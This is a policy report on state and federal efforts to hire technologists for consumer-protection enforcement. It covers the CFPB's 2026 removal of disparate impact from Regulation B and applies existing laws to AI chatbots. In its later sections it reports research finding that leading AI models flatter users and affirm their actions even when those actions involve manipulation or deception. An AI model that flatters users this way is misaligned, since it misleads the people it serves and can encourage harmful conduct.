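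In July a judge approved an agreement between the bureau and its union to pause mass layoffs until the Senate confirms a director (Berry, 2026, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*). Johnson said at his confirmation hearing that he had an "open mind" about how many staff the bureau needs (Law360, *Trump CFPB Pick Says He Has 'Open Mind' On Staffing Levels*). Vought's term ended on 1 August, and Mark Paoletta, the bureau's chief legal officer, became acting director. The Senate Banking Committee backed Johnson by 13 votes to 11 in September. The full Senate had still not voted in December, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged senators to confirm him (*Support for the Nomination of Brian Johnson*, 2026).

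In September 2026 a federal judge in Oregon ruled that the head of the bureau can't refuse to replenish its funding. Two other judges had reached similar decisions. Law360's *Ore. Judge Rejects CFPB Funding Cutoff Theory* reports that the administration had suspended the funding cutoff before the Oregon ruling, but that it had almost closed the bureau in 2025.

The court victories may not save the technologist team. The first people the bureau hired in 2022 were reaching the four-year limit on their appointments in 2026, and a freeze on layoffs presumably doesn't stop appointments from expiring.

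### The new fair-lending rule

The bureau also changed the law that its exam teams had applied. On 22 April 2026 it published a final rule that removed disparate impact from Regulation B, effective 21 July. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and restricted lending programmes aimed at disadvantaged groups. The bureau said the changes would help lenders comply by "clarifying the obligations imposed by the statute" (CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026)). It holds that the Act doesn't cover disparate impact. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments and that, by the bureau's own account, most of the commenters were opposed.

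The bureau had already told Congress, in its spring 2026 report, that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and looked instead for direct evidence of intentional discrimination (Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026)). An exam team now has little reason to build Model B, because a smaller disparity at the same accuracy doesn't show that anyone meant to discriminate. Examiners looking for intent are more likely to read emails. Technologists would still be useful for finding inputs that stand in for race. They could also test whether lenders give the true reasons for refusals, since none of the rule's three main changes concerns those reasons.

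Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The non-profits National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy filed the first in Washington with BLDS and the software company SolasAI. BLDS also has a commercial interest, because lenders have less reason to pay for statistical tests for a kind of discrimination that the regulator ignores. The National Urban League and an association of community development corporations filed the second in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

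Even if both lawsuits fail, disparate impact will still matter to lenders because it remains in force under the federal Fair Housing Act and many state laws. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advised lenders not to abandon disparate impact analysis altogether. California, Massachusetts and New Jersey have especially strict rules, so a lender there may still have to show a state enforcer that it looked for a Model B.

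## Her case to the states for in-house technologists

If a lender tells a state attorney general that no Model B exists, someone in that office has to be able to check. *Working with Technologists* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) advises attorneys general, insurance commissioners and other state regulators, mostly on what to do with technologists once they are hired. The bureau's earlier guide was about hiring them. The toolkit came out in July 2025, five months after the bureau dismissed its own technologists. All four authors had been senior technologists in federal agencies. They include Edelson and Jonathan Mayer, a former chief AI officer of the Justice Department.

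It comes with a template that any office can copy and change, Georgetown Law's *Working with Technologists at [Insert Agency / Organization]* (2025). The template follows a case through five stages, and Meyer's stories from the October 2025 podcast illustrate most of them.

### From the first lead to the settlement

Before an investigation starts, technologists look for cases. They read a product's public documentation and judge whether a reported practice is technically plausible and how common it is. Meyer told Sherman and colleagues that some offices open a case only because someone in the office has a friend of a friend with the problem. She had her own team pitch cases regularly because technologists tend to look for faults that affect a whole system.

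The next stage is discovery, when the agency demands documents and data. A technologist can name the exact records to request and catch requests that are vague enough for the company to evade or broad enough to burden it needlessly. Meyer's question about version control and her refusal to accept a sample the company had chosen both belong to this stage. She said the rule in many offices with a technologist was "sampling is for ice cream". The template also suggests asking for a full data set when a company complains that producing part of it is too much work, because picking out records can take more effort than copying a whole database.

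An office that takes all the data needs somewhere to store it. Edelson found that the Justice Department's Antitrust Division couldn't run the investigations it wanted to, even in agriculture, because every business now produces so much data. She helped the division win a $44 million modernisation programme, which she thought was about half finished in October 2025. Few state offices could afford anything similar.

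During the investigation, technologists read what the company has handed over, look for gaps and test the product. Meyer did this kind of work with the analytics code and the small newspaper's tracking pixel, and would do the same with the A/B tests of a chatbot that flatters its users. For a dark pattern, she would also get the performance targets of the team that built the screen where it appears.

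If the case goes to court, technologists draft the technical parts of the complaint, make diagrams and help the lawyers prepare to question the company's witnesses. The toolkit still has a role for outside experts, whose reports the technologists explain to the rest of the team. In a settlement, technologists turn a vague goal such as "improve transparency" into terms somebody can check. For example, a company might have to tell customers which firm bought their data and when, instead of warning them that a breach may have affected them.

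No single person could do all of this well, and Meyer said that in many states "one dude" leads all work on consumer protection and privacy. A small office should probably assign its first technologist to discovery, because even a good analyst can't analyze records that nobody requested.

### How well her argument holds up

Meyer's most convincing claim is that the evidence is in technical records. Edelson said engineers may save the state of their code several times a day, and that logs record which version ran where and when. Lawyers who have never heard of these records can't demand them. The records are less helpful with a machine-learning model, because nobody writes down why it rejected a particular applicant.

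She also says that an expert who arrives for the trial comes too late. An office could hire a consultant on the first day if its lawyers knew they needed one, but Meyer's stories suggest that they often won't know. This is a good reason to have somebody technical around from the start, though that person could be a part-time adviser.

There is less evidence for the claim that in-house staff are cheaper. Meyer vouched for it on the podcast ("I promise"), and Edelson said she had saved the government a lot compared with her pay, but neither gave figures. In a 2023 paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, on which Meyer commented, Sitaraman and Eyre cited a study of public transport projects. The study found a common view that consultants cost three times as much as in-house capacity, but building a railway is not much like investigating a company.

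Whether hiring a technologist is cheaper than paying an outside expert depends on how many cases an office has. Suppose an expert charges $500 an hour and a technologist earns $150,000 a year, both invented figures. The expert's bill equals the technologist's salary after 300 hours, or seven and a half weeks of full-time work. An office with several technical cases a year would soon need more than that, while an office with one small case might never need that much.

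Meyer's warning about lobbyists mostly concerns lawmakers. She told The Capitol Forum that the problem had in some sense got worse, because Congress had gone from having no technical expertise to having lobbyists "banging down the door". Attorneys general depend less on what companies choose to tell them, since they can issue subpoenas, but they still sometimes work closely with the industry. For example, the attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah launched an AI task force with OpenAI and Microsoft as partners, according to Kelley Drye's *State Attorneys General Announce AI Task Force*.

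Hiring from the tech industry carries its own risk of industry influence. Sitaraman and Eyre wanted to limit that risk by having technologists give neutral advice and leave regulatory policy to others. Meyer and her co-authors want technologists in an agency's leadership, with a say in its priorities. This makes it harder for lawyers to ignore technical advice, but it also makes an office's conflict-of-interest rules more important.

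Finally, Meyer argues that technologists help small firms. She thinks big companies would like rules so complicated that only they can comply, and that technical staff can write bright-line rules that a start-up can follow without hiring lobbyists. She gave no example of such a rule, and the state laws she most wants to use, which ban unfair and deceptive practices, are among the least precise. A more modest benefit, that companies get clearer questions, has better support. Ron De Jesus, a privacy officer at a compliance vendor, said in Bloomberg Government's *Privacy Law Enforcement Enhanced By States’ Tech Hiring Push* (2025) that regulators who understood technology would make companies' lives easier "to an extent".

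### Borrowing, buying or sharing expertise

The toolkit suggests that offices that can't hire yet ask their state's digital service for help, borrow staff from another agency, or bring in U.S. Digital Response, which helps governments with urgent projects for free. They can also call a local university. An academic is a good choice for studying a product anyone can use, and may build an office's question into a research project. It's harder for academics to work with confidential company records, because they need to publish and have other work.

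Training lawyers is even cheaper. In August 2025, Meyer and Nguyen taught at a two-day Georgetown course on AI for congressional and federal staff, according to Georgetown Law's *2025 Tech Foundations for Government Staff* (2025). Meyer has also described a training session where government workers played bingo with the nonsense that companies tell them. A game like that can teach lawyers to ask better follow-up questions, but not how to retrain a credit model.

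Sitaraman and Eyre made a broader case against consultants. They argued that an agency that outsources its technical work loses the knowledge it needs to manage the contractors, citing Denmark, whose government found it had lost control of its own IT projects. They also warned that consulting firms may be partners of the companies an agency regulates. The loss of knowledge matters most for systems an agency has to run for years, while the conflict of interest is the bigger worry for a single investigation.

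Their own proposal was a US Artificial Intelligence Service, which the president could create by executive order. Its staff would serve for up to four years and help any federal agency that wanted to use AI or regulate it. A central team could recruit specialists who wouldn't have enough work at any single agency. However, under the draft order, the service would give regulators technical guidance only when they asked, which is the usual weakness of a central team.

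Another weakness became clear in 2025, when the president turned USDS, the model for Sitaraman and Eyre's service, into the DOGE service. A president can redirect a White House team as easily as create one, although the bureau's technologists were hardly safer. Sitaraman and Eyre write only briefly about the states, which they suggest might set up their own versions of the service. That could work well in a small state, where the attorney general, the insurance commissioner and the banking regulator might each have too little work for a technologist.

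### What the states have done

In June 2025, Bloomberg Government reported that at least six states were hiring technologists for privacy work: California, Texas, Oregon, Connecticut, Minnesota and Delaware. Oregon said it had modelled its approach on the FTC and the CFPB after seeing how in-house technical staff had helped both agencies. This is the clearest sign that the federal programmes Meyer worked on influenced the states.

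California's privacy agency, which is separate from its attorney general, pointed to its cases against Honda and the clothing company Todd Snyder. Michael Macko, its deputy director of enforcement, said investigators had looked closely at how the companies' systems handled privacy requests. Earlier enforcement had focused on privacy policies and other online documents. Macko said the best way to do this newer work was "with a team of attorneys and technologists". He was describing his own agency, and a careful lawyer can also test whether a company honours a request, so the Honda case is an example of the approach but doesn't prove that it requires technologists.

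By October 2025 Meyer believed "20, maybe" of the state attorneys general had some technical staff. She included investigators who happened to have a technical background, so her figure is broader than Bloomberg Government's count of states that were recruiting. Nobody seems to have published a count for 2026. In June 2026 she said former technologists from the bureau, the FTC and the Justice Department were working in states and cities, where they could continue work that had stalled in Washington.

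The biggest recent step was in New York. On 17 November 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit that will enforce the state's AI laws and give technical help to investigations across her office. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that Cristy Phillips, previously special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, heads the unit. It doesn't report how many technologists the unit will have.

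Bloomberg Government found that some states had set aside money for technologists, while others were using budgets that other lawsuits had already stretched. One way to ease the strain is to share staff, which seven attorneys general and California's privacy agency agreed to do in April 2025 as part of an agreement to cooperate on privacy cases.

### "Every law is an AI law"

If Meyer is right that every law is an AI law, these offices can start work before their legislatures pass new laws. Most states have what she calls a mini FTC Act, a state version of the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices. She said people should ask whether their attorney general could do anything that Lina Khan did at the FTC.

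Meyer helped apply the idea to children in November 2025. EPIC's *How Existing Laws Apply to AI Chatbots for Kids and Teens* (2025) introduces a guide that she wrote with Nguyen, the former FTC official Samuel Levine and lawyers at EPIC, a privacy group. The guide matches common complaints about chatbots to laws that enforcers already have. The federal children's privacy law has rules on parental consent and how long companies keep children's data. Some state privacy laws restrict targeted advertising to minors and the sale of their data. A state can use its law against deception if a company makes false claims about its chatbot's safety.

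Some of the existing laws in the guide are new ones that legislators wrote with AI in mind, including state laws on AI mental health tools and "companion" chatbots. Older laws are also in use. Kentucky's attorney general has brought a chatbot case under laws on data privacy and unfair and deceptive practices, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*.

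### Does an attorney general need someone like her?

Meyer's June 2026 argument for holding AI companies liable seems to leave less for technologists to do. *It's Time to Hold AI Companies Liable* (Meyer, 2026) urged more states to follow Florida, whose attorney general had opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and sued it. A man had exchanged messages with ChatGPT until minutes before he shot nine people at Florida State University, killing two. Meyer wrote that AI companies would like to debate their novel technology, for instance whether an AI is alive, but she would ask what the executives knew and when. She argued that the case against the tobacco companies depended on executives having known the danger and hidden it, not on how a cigarette worked.

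Five days later she told The Capitol Forum that attorneys general "don't even need somebody like me" to ask such basic questions. That seems to conflict with her advice to put a technologist on the case team from the start.

Meyer is right that lawyers can ask AI companies questions, but getting an answer and knowing whether it is true takes more than asking. In late 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to AI companies about flattering and harmful chatbots and requested commitments by 16 January 2026 (Inside Investigator's *Tong, 41 other AGs turn to AI execs*). If Meyer's estimate of 20 offices with technical staff was about right, at least half of the offices that signed had no technical staff. But she thinks the companies have largely ignored the letter.

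One of her examples shows why. In 2023 OpenAI promised a safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured, and the New Yorker reported that the team got between 1% and 2%. Any lawyer can see the problem, but OpenAI could dispute how to count the computing power, and somebody would have to go through its usage records. Florida's lawsuit also uses product liability law, which probably makes the design of ChatGPT part of the case.

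Flattery raises the same issue. Cheng (2025) found that 11 leading AI models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when the users mentioned manipulation or deception. Meyer pointed out that researchers had been able to compare flattering chatbots with one that didn't flatter, which means companies don't have to build them this way. As with Model B, a workable alternative makes the flaw look more like a choice. University researchers can make such comparisons without a subpoena, but they can't see a company's internal tests, which might show that it knew about the flaw.

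Meyer says the remedies she wants are not "particularly high tech". They include product recalls, better channels for whistleblowers and executive pay that depends on safety. She also wants a company to tell users which of their messages came from a model it withdrew for being too flattering. Even that requires someone to match messages to model versions and check that the company has told users correctly. Her position makes most sense if a lawyer can open one of these cases alone but will need technical help to finish it.

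### Gaps in the law, and pressure from Washington

A technologist can't help much if the conduct is legal. Brennen, Frazier and Vinals Musquera agreed in *Are Existing Consumer Protections Enough for AI?* (2025) that much existing law covers AI, but they found several gaps. Most states let insurers use data that stands in for a protected characteristic such as religion. No federal or state law required insurers to test the accuracy of the AI models they use for pricing and claims. General consumer protection laws also tend to work only after someone has been harmed, because they don't require companies to audit their algorithms or assess the risks beforehand.

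So "every law is an AI law" is a good answer to a company that claims to be exempt, but it doesn't show that the laws are adequate. New duties could also make technologists more useful, since a company that has to test its model will have results for them to examine. New York is trying both new duties and in-house technologists. From 1 January 2027, its new unit will enforce a law that requires developers of certain advanced models to publish their safety practices and promptly report serious safety problems.

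But AI-specific laws are easier targets for opponents. Colorado repealed its AI law after pressure from industry and the federal government (Benesch's *AI Reporter July 2026* (2026)). In December 2025 the White House ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws (Weaver, Cease and Kromm, *2025's most notable state AG activity by the numbers*). OpenAI, Google and Meta have called for national standards in place of 50 sets of state rules (Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025)). They have a point about cost, and learning 50 sets of rules would be hardest for the small firms that Meyer wants to help.

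Thirty-six attorneys general from both parties urged Congress in November 2025 not to stop states from making or enforcing AI laws before it had set national standards. The Great American AI Act now also threatens those laws. The bill, still a discussion draft in November 2026, would override state AI regulation and authorise $100 million a year for a federal centre on AI standards. Its final wording will matter a great deal to Meyer's strategy, because a ban on laws written specifically for AI would leave the mini FTC Acts alone, while a ban on applying any state law to AI would take away the powers she wants technologists to help states use.
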